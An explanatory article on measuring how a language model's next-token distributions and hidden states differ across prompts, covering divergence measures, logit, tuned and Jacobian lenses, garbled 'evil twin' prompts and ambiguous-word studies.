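# Comparing a language model's internal representations across prompts with divergence measures

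## What is compared, and with which divergences

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. Different prompts generally lead to different probabilities, and researchers often want to know how much they differ, for example to check whether a model treats a rephrased question like the original or whether its answer shifts when the user mentions being a woman. A divergence measures this difference. It is zero when two probability distributions P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It need not be symmetric, so the divergence of P from Q can differ from that of Q from P.

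Researchers choose which distributions to take from the model and which divergence to use to compare them. For the same pair of prompts, one divergence can be small and another infinite.

### From a prompt to a next-token distribution

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model of 2019 on which much of this research began, has a vocabulary of 50,257. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 48 in that model. The vector that the model holds at one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the step from one layer to the next as

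hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the hidden state after layer l, and h′ₗ is the state between the layer's two operations. The attention module, Attn, brings in information from other token positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then transforms that information and often retrieves facts. The formula leaves out some rescaling. Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, so the state at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

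After the last layer the model rescales the hidden state at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix U, the unembedding, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This produces one score per token, the logits z. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

The result is the next-token distribution. To write a whole response, the model samples a token from it, appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

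### What two prompts can be compared on

The next-token distribution is the easiest object to compare, because it takes one run of the model per prompt and the probabilities are exact. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares the distribution over the first token of an answer when the prompt hints at the user's identity with the distribution when it does not. But this distribution covers only one token, and two answers may open with "Sure" and "Certainly" and then agree word for word, or both open with "The" and then have nothing in common.

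Comparing whole responses avoids this problem. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. But GPT-2 has about 10⁹⁴ possible responses of twenty tokens, which is too many to sum over, so researchers sample responses and estimate the divergence from the sample. Alternatively, they compare only a few answer options, such as the letters A to D, and rescale the model's probabilities for these to add up to one. The comparison is then exact and quick to compute again, but it ignores any probability the model gave to a refusal or to an answer in another form.

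Both objects belong to the output, but researchers can also compare prompts inside the network. A tool called a lens turns the hidden state at each layer into a token distribution. Comparing the two prompts' distributions at each layer gives a list of values called a layer profile. Researchers can also compare hidden states directly, without turning them into token distributions. A single hidden state is a point, not a distribution, but the hidden states from many prompts of one kind form a cloud of points that can be compared with the cloud from another kind. Distances between clouds include the Wasserstein distance, defined below, and the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity of points within each cloud with the average similarity between the clouds.

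### Five divergences and one example

Suppose a model reads "They sat down on the" after two different opening paragraphs, and its distribution covers only three continuations. The distribution is P = (0.5, 0.5, 0) after the first opening and Q = (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) after the second.

| Token | P | Q | Equal mixture M | Chance that the first prompt produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| couch | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 36% |
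| sofa | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.295 | 85% |
| floor | 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0% |

The last column assumes that either prompt was equally likely to begin with.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average, under the first distribution, of the log ratio of the first to the second:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) ln( P(t) / Q(t) )

For the example this is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.09), or −0.29 + 0.86, which is about 0.56 nats. A nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural, and equals about 1.44 bits. Someone who sees tokens drawn independently from P, and is trying to tell whether they came from P or Q, gains on average 0.56 nats of evidence for P with each draw. Ten draws give an average of 5.6 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 280 to 1.

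In the other direction, KL(Q‖P) averages over Q, which gives "floor" a probability of 0.01. P gives it zero, so that token contributes 0.01 ln(0.01/0) and the divergence is infinite. This makes sense because a single "floor" proves that the tokens did not come from P, but it also means that a token with 1% of the probability determines the whole result. A softmax never yields an exact zero, so a real model's divergence would be finite, though not much easier to interpret. If P gave "floor" a probability of one in a million, KL(Q‖P) would be about 0.47 nats; at one in a trillion, it would be 0.60. Dropping "floor" and rescaling the other two tokens would give 0.39. Exact zeros do occur when the probabilities are counts from a finite sample of responses, or when a program keeps only the most likely tokens.

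The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, removes the problem by comparing each distribution with their equal mixture M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The two halves are 0.096 and 0.126 nats, and their average is about 0.11. Swapping P and Q doesn't change the result. Because M always contains at least half of each distribution, no ratio inside the logarithm exceeds 2, so JSD never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats. "Floor" now adds only 0.003. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same reasons for preferring JSD to KL, and they apply well to its data, where the first piece of a film title can be likely under one prompt and nearly impossible under the other. JSD is also a sum over tokens, so researchers can see which tokens contribute most to a high value. In the high-divergence cases inspected in that paper, 20 tokens out of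 vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 accounted for over 90% of the total.

If a fair coin decides which of two prompts the model receives, the JSD between the two next-token distributions is the mutual information between prompt and token. It measures how much, on average, seeing one sampled token reduces an observer's uncertainty about which prompt was used. That uncertainty starts at ln 2, or 0.693 nats. After "couch", which comes up 70% of the time, the chances of the two prompts are 36 to 64, and 0.652 nats of uncertainty remain. After "sofa", 0.427 nats remain, and after "floor", none. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.582 nats, so the JSD is 0.111 nats, which means that one token supplies on average 16% of the information needed to identify the prompt.

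JSD is still not a distance in the strict sense, because it can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The JSD from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is 0.693, but the two steps through (0.5, 0.5) are only 0.216 each, or 0.432 in total. The square root of JSD is a metric, so it always satisfies the inequality. In this example it is 0.83 directly and 0.93 by the detour, and for P and Q it is 0.33. The square root is therefore the better choice for clustering prompts or drawing them on a map.

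Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₜ |P(t) − Q(t)|

The differences are 0.4, 0.41 and 0.01, so total variation, which is half their sum, is 0.41. Total variation is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Here that event is "the next token is *sofa*", with probability 0.5 under P and 0.09 under Q. If the observer in the coin-toss example guesses the likelier prompt after each token, they will be right with probability (1 + 0.41)/2, or 70.5% of the time, and no strategy does better. A change from 0.40 to 0.41 counts the same in total variation as a change from 0 to 0.01, but the second change can make KL infinite.

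The Hellinger distance starts from the overlap of the distributions, the sum of √(P(t)Q(t)) over all tokens:

H(P, Q) = √( 1 − Σₜ √(P(t) Q(t)) )

The overlap is 0.883, and H is about 0.34 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no token in common). Papers define H differently, so readers need to check which version is in use. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002), a standard comparison of such measures, omits a factor of 1/√2, so its scale runs to √2 and the same pair scores 0.48; other papers report the square. Hellinger distance is useful mainly because overlaps multiply across independent draws. Ten independent tokens from each distribution overlap by 0.883¹⁰, or 0.29, and lie at a Hellinger distance of 0.84. KL is convenient in a similar way because it adds across independent draws. The tokens of a real response are not independent, but a version of the rule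 for KL still holds. The divergence between two distributions over responses equals the sum of the next-token divergences at each position, averaged over responses to the first prompt.

Nothing so far has used the fact that a couch and a sofa are the same piece of furniture. Replace the three tokens with "yes", "no" and "maybe", and every value above stays as it was, although the model has now changed its mind about something. The reason lies in the form of the formulas. Gibbs and Su point out that KL, total variation and the squared Hellinger distance all belong to one family, the f-divergences:

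Σₜ Q(t) f( P(t) / Q(t) )

with f(x) = x ln x for KL, |x − 1|/2 for total variation and (√x − 1)² for the squared Hellinger distance on their scale. JSD belongs to the family as well. Each term of the sum concerns one token and its two probabilities. No term contains a pair of different tokens, so there is no place where the nearness of "couch" to "sofa" could enter.

The Wasserstein distance makes a place for it. Think of P as a pile of earth over the tokens and of Q as the shape it should take. Moving one unit of probability from token s to token t costs c(s, t), and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

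W(P, Q) = min over γ of Σ γ(s, t) c(s, t)

where γ(s, t) is the amount that goes from s to t, and a valid plan starts from P and ends at Q. In the example 0.40 must move from the second token to the first, and 0.01 from the second to the third. If couch and sofa lie 0.1 apart and floor lies 1 away from both, the distance is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. If the tokens are "yes", "no" and "maybe", with yes and no 1 apart and maybe halfway between, it is 0.40 + 0.005 = 0.405. If every move costs 1, it is 0.41, the total variation. That is no accident: total variation is the Wasserstein distance of someone who considers all tokens equally unlike. Without the costs the formula is undefined, and a researcher has to supply them, for instance from the distances between the tokens' vectors in the model. Whatever is wrong with those distances then goes into the result.

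### Reading a layer through a lens

Halfway up the network there are hidden states but no probabilities. The common lenses all make a distribution in the same way, which Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, put in one formula:

Qₗ = softmax( U · norm( Aₗ hₗ + bₗ ) )

U and the rescaling step "norm" come from the model itself. The matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ are meant to convert a hidden state from layer l into the form that the output step requires, and the lenses differ in how researchers obtain Aₗ and bₗ.

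The logit lens sets Aₗ to the identity matrix and bₗ to zero, in effect ignoring the remaining layers. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and found that its results on GPT-2 made sense. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right kind, and somewhere in the middle a fairly good guess formed, which the remaining layers refined. The method works as well as it does because the layers only add to the residual stream, so there is little pressure on the model to change coordinates between layers.

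The post's plots of the KL divergence between the final distribution and each layer's showed an enormous drop right after the first layer, as if the network discarded its input at once and then moved smoothly towards the output. A reader pointed out that these plots were incomplete, because KL is not a distance and does not trace a path through any space. When nostalgebraist plotted the divergence from the input instead, the jump was still there but far smaller, and some rare words remained quite visible for many layers.

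The logit lens does worse on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. To measure the lens's bias, they averaged its distribution over a large body of text and computed the KL divergence from the model's average output. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, this was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the same measure between the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits.

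Comparing two prompts through the same lens does not cancel this kind of bias. Suppose a lens gives 80% of its probability to the same few irrelevant tokens under both prompts and divides the other 20% in the proportions of P and Q. Total variation then falls from 0.41 to 0.08 and JSD from 0.11 to 0.02, although the information in the model's representations is unchanged. A low divergence in the early layers may therefore mean the model has not yet separated the prompts, or only that the lens does not detect the separation.

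Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. For each layer they train Aₗ and bₗ, without changing the model, to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible in KL divergence to the model's final one. They tested it on models of up to 20 billion parameters, and throughout it had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. The fit cannot be perfect, because an early layer does not contain the finished answer. On the smallest GPT-2, Pettyjohn and colleagues measured an average divergence of 0.54 nats between a tuned lens and the final output over the twelve layers. When they trained a lens on only the 512 likeliest tokens, a shortcut like dropping "floor" from the example, its average divergence was 0.90 nats, against 0.60 when they used the whole vocabulary.

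There is a more basic objection to the tuned lens, which is that its training rewards it for guessing the end of the story. Take a prompt that asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. A model presumably works out "heart" on the way to "four". Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argued in 2026 that a tuned lens tends to skip such steps and to show the final answer early. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, asks instead what effect a small change in a hidden state has on the final layer. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, give its matrix as

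Jₗ = average over texts x and positions t of Σ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), summed over t′ ≥ t

Each derivative is a matrix, called a Jacobian, that describes how a small change to the hidden state at position t changes the final hidden state there and at every later position. The Jacobian depends on the text, so researchers average it over a collection of ordinary passages (Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand) to keep only the general effect. The lens then has Aₗ = Jₗ and bₗ = 0. It requires no training, but fitting it takes one backward pass per passage for each entry in the hidden state. At the last layer Jₗ is the identity, so the Jacobian lens and the logit lens agree. *U-Space* (2026) uses the Jacobian lens to study uncertainty and reports that it works best after the first third of the network and before the last few layers.

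The choice of lens can determine what a comparison finds. If a second prompt asks how many legs a dog has, both answers are "four". A lens that skips ahead to the answer would show two nearly identical distributions in the middle layers, while one that shows intermediate steps would show "heart" for one prompt and "dog" for the other, with a JSD close to its maximum. Both values are valid, but they measure different things about the same two hidden states. Ignoring the rescaling, the logits for hidden states h and h′ differ by U Aₗ (h − h′), so a lens can show a difference between two prompts only in the directions that its matrix passes on to the vocabulary. A divergence of zero through one lens therefore does not show that the hidden states are the same.

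On actual models, the lenses disagree a good deal in the lower layers. *MicroLens* (2026) describes an experiment with questions about capitals in which researchers added to the last token's hidden state the direction that a lens associates with a different capital, to see whether the model would name that capital. The logit lens's direction worked for 90% of 79 items from layer 7 upwards. The Jacobian lens's direction reached that rate only from layer 28, near the top, where the two directions coincide. This doesn't establish which lens is better, because little reasoning remains to be done at the last token, which gives a direct push towards a word an advantage. But it shows that below the top layers the two lenses pick out different parts of the same vector.

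*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports something similar for the tuned lens. On Gemma-2-2B, a lens-based score for geography questions at layer 22 rose from 0.26 to 0.70 when a tuned lens replaced the logit lens. Yet the logit lens better predicted where an intervention would work. It picked the best layer, or nearly the best, for four of five kinds of task, while the tuned lens did so for one. By contrast, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that the same replacement made little difference to its results on 100 yes-or-no questions, though with one training run and only some of the layers. There seems to be no general correction factor, so it is sensible to repeat a layer comparison with a second lens.

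The Jacobian lens in particular needs checking on the model being studied, because one small independent experiment failed to reproduce its advantage on GPT-2. The experiment tested how well each lens could recover, from each layer, the token that the model itself would rank first. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested on GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 on GPT-2 medium, where the ranks at the remaining layer were 220 and 221. In the early layers of the small model, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the right token in the thousands, while the logit lens's typical rank for it was never worse than 43rd. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 passages instead of 30 barely changed the results. It also did worse than the logit lens on tokens up to five places ahead, a test much closer to its purpose than recovering the immediate next token.

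This does not refute the results on large models. GPT-2 is old and small, the logit lens works unusually well on it, and 150 passages are far fewer than a thousand. The experiment also showed that a lens can score well while producing mostly filler. After the experimenter deleted all but the largest 1% of the entries in its matrices, the Jacobian lens won at 7 of 11 layers, even though its top tokens were commas, spaces and other filler, with only nine different ones across 60 prompts. Common tokens like these often rank well by luck. Two prompts read through such a lens would look almost identical, even if their content were very different.

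A lens is also fitted to a particular model. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, used ready-made Jacobian lenses for Qwen and Llama models. The lens available for Gemma had been fitted to the version from before instruction tuning, so the researchers fitted a new one. Tuned lenses may transfer better between related models. Belrose and colleagues applied one fitted to LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, and found no significant loss in performance on conversations.

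These comparisons are observational, so a lens can show that two prompts lead to different distributions at layer 12 but not that the difference affects the answer. In a model with 8 billion parameters, Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the kinds of component where their lenses detected the most toxic language tended to be those where intervening reduced toxicity least, with a rank correlation of −0.43. Activation patching tests directly whether a difference affects the output. Researchers run the model on prompt A and store the hidden state at one layer and one position. They then run it on prompt B, replace the hidden state at the corresponding place with the stored one, and let the remaining layers run. If the output moves from B's usual distribution towards A's, the stored state carried information that the model uses to tell the prompts apart, and any of the divergences above can measure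 how far the output moved. If the output doesn't change, the model may not use the difference at that place, although later layers may also have compensated for the change or found the same information at another position. A patch from an unrelated third prompt serves as a control, because overwriting a hidden state can disturb the output whatever the new content is.

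## Readable and garbled prompts that produce similar output

Some strings of tokens look like gibberish to a person, yet a language model responds to them much as it would to an ordinary question. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024) studied such strings in *Prompts have evil twins*, where an "evil twin" is a garbled prompt that imitates a readable one. They found the twins by searching over tokens, using a KL divergence between prompts to guide the search, and they used the same divergence to support the claim that a twin behaves like its original.

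### A divergence over whole responses

The paper defines the distance D(p*‖p) from a readable prompt p* to another prompt p as the KL divergence between the model's distributions over whole responses to the two prompts. To estimate it, the researchers had the model write n responses to the readable prompt, typically 100, and averaged the log ratio of the probabilities P(dᵢ | p*) and P(dᵢ | p) that each response dᵢ has after the two prompts:

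D̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ ln P(dᵢ | p*) − ln P(dᵢ | p) ]

Both terms are easy to compute. The model processes each response once after the readable prompt and once after the garbled one, and the log probabilities it assigns to the response's tokens are summed each time. The model doesn't need to generate a response to the garbled prompt.

Only the second term depends on p, so minimizing D̂ means maximizing the sum of ln P(dᵢ | p), which selects the prompt under which the sampled responses are most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation, with the prompt as the unknown parameter and the responses as the data. The search can overfit these responses, so a fair score requires responses that the search did not use.

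The direction of the divergence also matters, because D averages over responses to the readable prompt. It penalizes a twin heavily for making those responses improbable but only lightly for also producing other text. A twin that produced the same distribution of responses as the readable prompt half the time, and unrelated text the other half, would score ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

The estimate is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative, although a true KL divergence cannot. Suppose, for example, that one in ten responses to the readable prompt is a numbered list, and that the twin lowers the log-probability of each such list by 44 nats without changing the relative probabilities of the other responses. The divergence is then 4.3 nats, nearly all of it due to the lists. A sample of ten responses has a 35% chance of containing no lists, in which case the estimate is −0.1 nats, because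 the twin gives the other responses slightly more probability than the readable prompt does. Even with 100 responses, the estimate has a standard deviation of 1.3 nats.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, propose a remedy that needs no further runs of the model. At each position in a sampled response, the ordinary estimate uses only the probabilities of the sampled token. Their method uses the whole next-token distribution, which the model has already computed. It calculates the exact KL divergence between the two distributions at each position and adds these up along the response. The new estimate is still correct on average, is never negative, and has variance no higher than that of the ordinary estimate. Amini and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning towards positive film reviews. With one response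 per prompt, both methods gave 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.11 for the new one and 0.16 for the old. A popular correction that also rules out negative values did much worse, giving 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The experiment compared two models, but the same method can be used unchanged to compare two prompts.

### Why the length of the response matters

The divergence over whole responses is the sum of the next-token divergences along the way, because the logarithm turns a product of token probabilities into a sum. With d₍<t₎ for the part of the response before position t,

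D(p*‖p) = Σₜ average over d₍<t₎ of KL( P(· | p*, d₍<t₎) ‖ P(· | p, d₍<t₎) )

where the averages run over responses to the readable prompt. No term is negative, so letting the responses run on can only raise the total. A score of 4.3 nats comes to 0.43 per token if the responses are 10 tokens long and to 0.043 if they are 100 tokens long. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the responses had similar lengths, and a score without a length is hard to interpret at all.

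A single position can also account for most of a large total divergence, for instance when two prompts lead to different opening words but the same predictions after that.

### What a score of 4.3 nats guarantees

For a prompt about the problems that AI might cause, a sensible paraphrase by GPT-4 scored 14.0 nats and the garbled prompt scored 4.3, so by this measure the garbled prompt was much closer to the original. For a single response to the original prompt, 14.0 nats corresponds to odds of 1.2 million to one against the paraphrase, and 4.3 nats to odds of about 74 to one against the garbled prompt. One response is therefore usually enough to tell even the garbled prompt from the original.

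The paper describes the twins as provably similar in behaviour and appeals to Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by the KL divergence:

TV ≤ √(D/2)

At 4.3 nats, the bound on total variation is √2.15, or about 1.47. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information here. The inequality is informative only when the divergence is below 2 nats, and it guarantees a total variation of at most 0.1 only when the divergence is at most 0.02 nats.

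A sharper inequality would not fix the argument, because pairs of prompts with a divergence of 4.3 nats can have very different total variations. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound on total variation, √(1 − e^(−D)), is always below 1, but at 4.3 nats it is 0.993. In the numbered-list example, the divergence was 4.3 nats and the total variation is only 0.10. A twin that leads to the original's distribution of responses once in 74 times, and to something entirely different otherwise, has a divergence of ln 74, which is also 4.3 nats, but a total variation of 0.99. Sampling responses to the garbled prompt, or computing the divergence in the other direction, would distinguish these two cases.

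The divergence does support a weaker claim, that the model predicts the next token fairly similarly after either prompt when given the same beginning of a response. If the responses are 100 tokens long, the average divergence per position is 0.043 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the average total variation between next-token distributions is at most 0.15. Part of this agreement is due to the shared beginning, which may determine much of what follows whatever the prompt was.

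The score also does not measure similarity of meaning. The paper lists results for 100 instructions on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023. In the selection below, the last column gives the lowest score among the garbled prompts for each instruction.

| Original prompt | Readable alternative | Score of the alternative (nats) | Lowest garbled score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare and contrast the cultures of China and Japan. | The same without the full stop | −0.0 | 4.3 |
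| How does Newton's Second Law of Motion apply to a rocking chair? | Describe Newton's Second Law of Motion. | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| When were atomic weapons first used? | Describe the first instance when atomic weapons were used | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| What is the most efficient way of sharing data between two computers? | The same with "to share" for "of sharing" | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| What fractional part of a wall can Heidi paint in 9 minutes, if the whole takes 45? | The same with "how much" for "what fractional part" | 20.5 | 18.0 |

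Replacing "of sharing" with "to share" gives a KL divergence of 9.3 nats without changing the question, while dropping the rocking chair changes the question but gives only 2.8. The second figure is probably lower because Vicuna begins both answers by stating Newton's law, so the responses differ little until the chair comes up, if it comes up at all. In the Heidi question, the answer is a fifth of the wall under either wording, but the model may write it as a fraction, a percentage or a worked solution, and KL divergence includes these differences even when the meaning is the same. Many faithful paraphrases therefore fail to produce the low divergence that the garbled prompts did, which makes the contrast between 4.3 and 14.0 less strange than it first appears.

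The 4.3 is also better than the scores of many twins. On Pythia, a family of open models that only continue text, the twins' average score over 100 prompts ranged from 13.3 nats on the smallest model to 21.0 on the second largest. Melamed and colleagues report that twins found on one model also work on others. On the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, its own twins averaged 19.7 nats, and twins from the 70-million-parameter model averaged 28.5. We can't judge whether 28.5 is near or far without knowing what unrelated prompts score on the same model. Comparing scores across models doesn't help either. The large model's twins scored 18.0 on the small model, lower than the 19.7 on their own, probably because a small model's output changes less with any change of prompt.

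### The same pairs, layer by layer

A model may produce similar output from two prompts without processing them in the same way. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) tested this in 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters, eight instruction-tuned (trained further to follow instructions) and nine base models without that training. They applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the last token of each prompt at every layer, then computed the KL divergence between the readable prompt's distribution and the garbled one's.

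In the instruction-tuned models, the representations of the two prompts started out close, moved apart gradually in the middle layers, and converged sharply in the last few. In base models, they tended to differ from the early layers on, but they also converged sharply in the last few.

Part of that return follows from how the researchers chose their pairs. They stopped the search once the estimated divergence over whole responses had fallen to 5 nats, and kept a pair only if its final estimate was at most 10. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual output, so the last value in the profile is the divergence for the first token of the response. That is the first term in the sum over positions given above, and since no term is negative, it cannot exceed the total. Apart from errors in the estimate, every pair therefore had to end at or below 10 nats. The filter doesn't limit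 the divergence in the middle layers or determine how late the return happens, so the divergence in the middle and the sharpness of the return are real findings. In a study of ambiguous words, described in the next section, the pairs were chosen in the opposite way.

The filter also complicates the comparison between an instruction-tuned model and its base version, because their profiles describe different sets of prompts. Out of 1,200 prompts, 1,079 pairs passed for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B and only 532 for the base version. For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, fewer pairs passed for the tuned version (765) than for the base version (891).

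A simpler explanation for the early layers may be the final token of each prompt. Chat models wrap the user's text in a fixed template, which normally ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The 2024 study kept this template during its search. If the follow-up did the same and read the hidden state at the end of the template, both prompts had the same last token in every instruction-tuned model, so their hidden states started from the same vector. Base models have no template. In one of the study's Pythia examples, the readable prompt ends in a full stop and the garbled one ends in a question mark, a bracket and a full stop, which the tokenizer treats as a different token. Since the logit lens often shows little more than the input token in early layers, the divergence profiles would then start low in tuned models and high in base models even if both kinds processed the prompts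 in the same way. Repeating the measurement with the same final token in all prompts would show whether this explanation is correct.

In the follow-up, Melamed and colleagues also trained a logistic regression probe at each layer to tell whether a prompt was readable or garbled from a few entries of the hidden state. They chose the entries whose averages differed most between the two kinds of prompt. The probes were highly accurate even with very few entries, including at layers where the lens shows the pair to be close. As a control, they trained probes to separate readable prompts from other readable prompts, and these did no better than chance, as expected. Probes trained to separate readable prompts from random ones were also close to chance, which is puzzling because random tokens ought to be at least as easy to recognize as optimized ones.

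It is less clear what the probes detect. Garbled prompts contain rarer tokens than readable ones, and in a base model they often end differently, so a probe could succeed by detecting an unusual last token. To test whether the entries that distinguish the two kinds of prompt affect the output, the researchers set them to zero and measured how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. Zeroing these entries had a greater effect than zeroing random ones. The effect was not consistently larger for garbled prompts than for readable ones, although in some models it was pronounced at the first and last layers. *Intriguing properties of language models*, the George Washington University research group's own summary, concludes that the two kinds of prompt are separable inside the model, but that the evidence does not support a dedicated subspace that alone explains why the garbled ones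 work.

That conclusion seems right, but zeroing is a crude method. It can push a hidden state into a region that the model doesn't normally use, and a list of ten tokens doesn't show shifts in probability among them. Activation patching between the two prompts of a pair would be a more direct test, because it replaces the state with one that the model produces itself.

### Are the garbled prompts really nonsense?

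Many of the twins are partly readable. The one that scored 0.7 on the question about atomic weapons contains the phrase "when atomic weapons". Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined which tokens in garbled prompts affect the output. Their twins had to meet a different standard. Each had ten tokens and had to make the model produce one exact continuation, about eight tokens long on average, when it always chose the most likely next token. Such a match identifies the most likely token at each step but does not measure the other probabilities, so the results help explain the twins of Melamed and colleagues but do not confirm their scores.

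On Pythia-6.9B, the researchers could delete at least one token from 73% of 208 garbled prompts without changing the continuation. They almost never deleted the last token, which was often sensible. For example, one garbled prompt about antibodies ends in "they", and the model continues "attack the body's own tissues." Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the garbled prompts never occur in the model's training text, but the last token and the first token of the continuation form a pair about as common as those in ordinary prose. Some of the tokens that could not be deleted were keywords, which only a few words of related meaning could replace, and others were fillers, which hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace.

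Readable prompts behaved in much the same way, and on average 61% of their tokens could be removed. They were four times as long as the garbled prompts, which makes redundancy more likely, but 95% of them had removable tokens even among the last ten. The results of the follow-up by Melamed and colleagues are consistent with this. In a small model trained on children's stories, deleting the full stop from "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." shifted the distribution of continuations by 14.8 nats, while deleting "Tom" shifted it by 7.7. The most influential token in the sentence's garbled counterpart was also a full stop, at 16.2 nats.

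The 2024 paper reports a result that seems to conflict with this picture but is compatible with what Rakotonirina and colleagues found. It replaced single tokens with a placeholder for unknown words, and this generally changed the output more for garbled prompts than for readable ones, as if the garbled prompts needed every token. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 replacements for each token and found that 76% of tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. A token may have many harmless substitutes even if the placeholder isn't one of them. A replacement can also shift a lot of probability, which increases the KL divergence, without changing the most likely continuation.

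Token order also matters, though how much depends on the model. In the 2024 study, shuffling the tokens changed the output less for garbled prompts than for their readable originals in nearly every pair on Pythia. On Mistral-7B, shuffling changed the output less for the readable prompts in three out of four pairs. In Rakotonirina and colleagues' stricter test on Pythia-6.9B, shuffling changed almost all of the continuation for both kinds of prompt, leaving a word overlap of 0.03 for garbled prompts and 0.02 for readable ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

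Asking a model questions about garbled text tests more directly whether the text carries information. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for garbled versions of short passages from which two models could reconstruct the original. They gave these garbled passages to five other models, with questions in plain English. When the passages described invented entities, so that the models could not answer from memory, accuracy was 80% with the garbled text and 98% with the original. On simple arithmetic problems, the figures were 54% and 88%.

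The garbled passages often keep the important words. The garbled version of one problem about starfish still contains the numbers 7, 5 and 14 and the words "starfish" and "arms". But keywords alone do not account for the results. When Duan and colleagues kept every word of the original passages but shuffled them and inserted stray symbols, the same models correctly answered only 54% of the questions about invented entities and 27% of the arithmetic problems.

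## The same word in two meanings

Melamed and colleagues selected very different prompts that led to similar output. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, instead placed the same word in two sentences that give it different meanings, such as a river bank and a bank that takes deposits, and kept the pairs that led to different output. They followed each pair through the layers of three models. The angle between the hidden states for the two uses of a word grew in the middle layers and partly shrank again in the late ones, but the KL divergence between the two uses was largest in the late layers.

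The study aimed to explain a mismatch reported in *Lost in Disambiguation* (Capone, Auriemma and colleagues, 2024). In that paper, instruction-tuned models rated how similar two uses of a word were. Their ratings agreed moderately with people's ratings but did not correlate with the cosine similarity of the models' own vectors for the word. If a model's late hidden states understate a difference that its output expresses, that would explain the mismatch.

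### Angles and divergences by layer

The three models were GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28) and Qwen2.5-32B (64). After screening, each model had between 156 and 167 pairs of homonyms, words with unrelated meanings, and between 86 and 94 pairs of words that have acquired a newer sense, such as "mouse". At every layer, Scott and colleagues took the hidden states h and h′ at the ambiguous word and computed their cosine distance:

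d(h, h′) = 1 − (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Cosine distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite, regardless of their lengths. The researchers also multiplied both states by the unembedding U, as in the logit lens. They then computed the cosine distance between the resulting logits, and the KL divergence between the resulting token distributions.

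The table gives the results for homonyms in early, middle and late layers. The GPT-2 figures are averages and the others medians.

| Model | Cosine distance between hidden states | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.069, 0.215, 0.167 | 2.08, 10.70, 16.45 nats |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | ranks 0.14, 0.46, 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | ranks 0.14, 0.53, 0.89 |

For Llama and Qwen, the researchers reported ranks because some KL values were infinite. A rank of 0.82 means the typical value from the late layers was larger than 82% of the values from all layers. Words with a newer sense gave almost the same results. In GPT-2, their cosine distance went from 0.064 to 0.188 to 0.153, and their KL divergence went from 1.40 to 8.60 to 16.00 nats.

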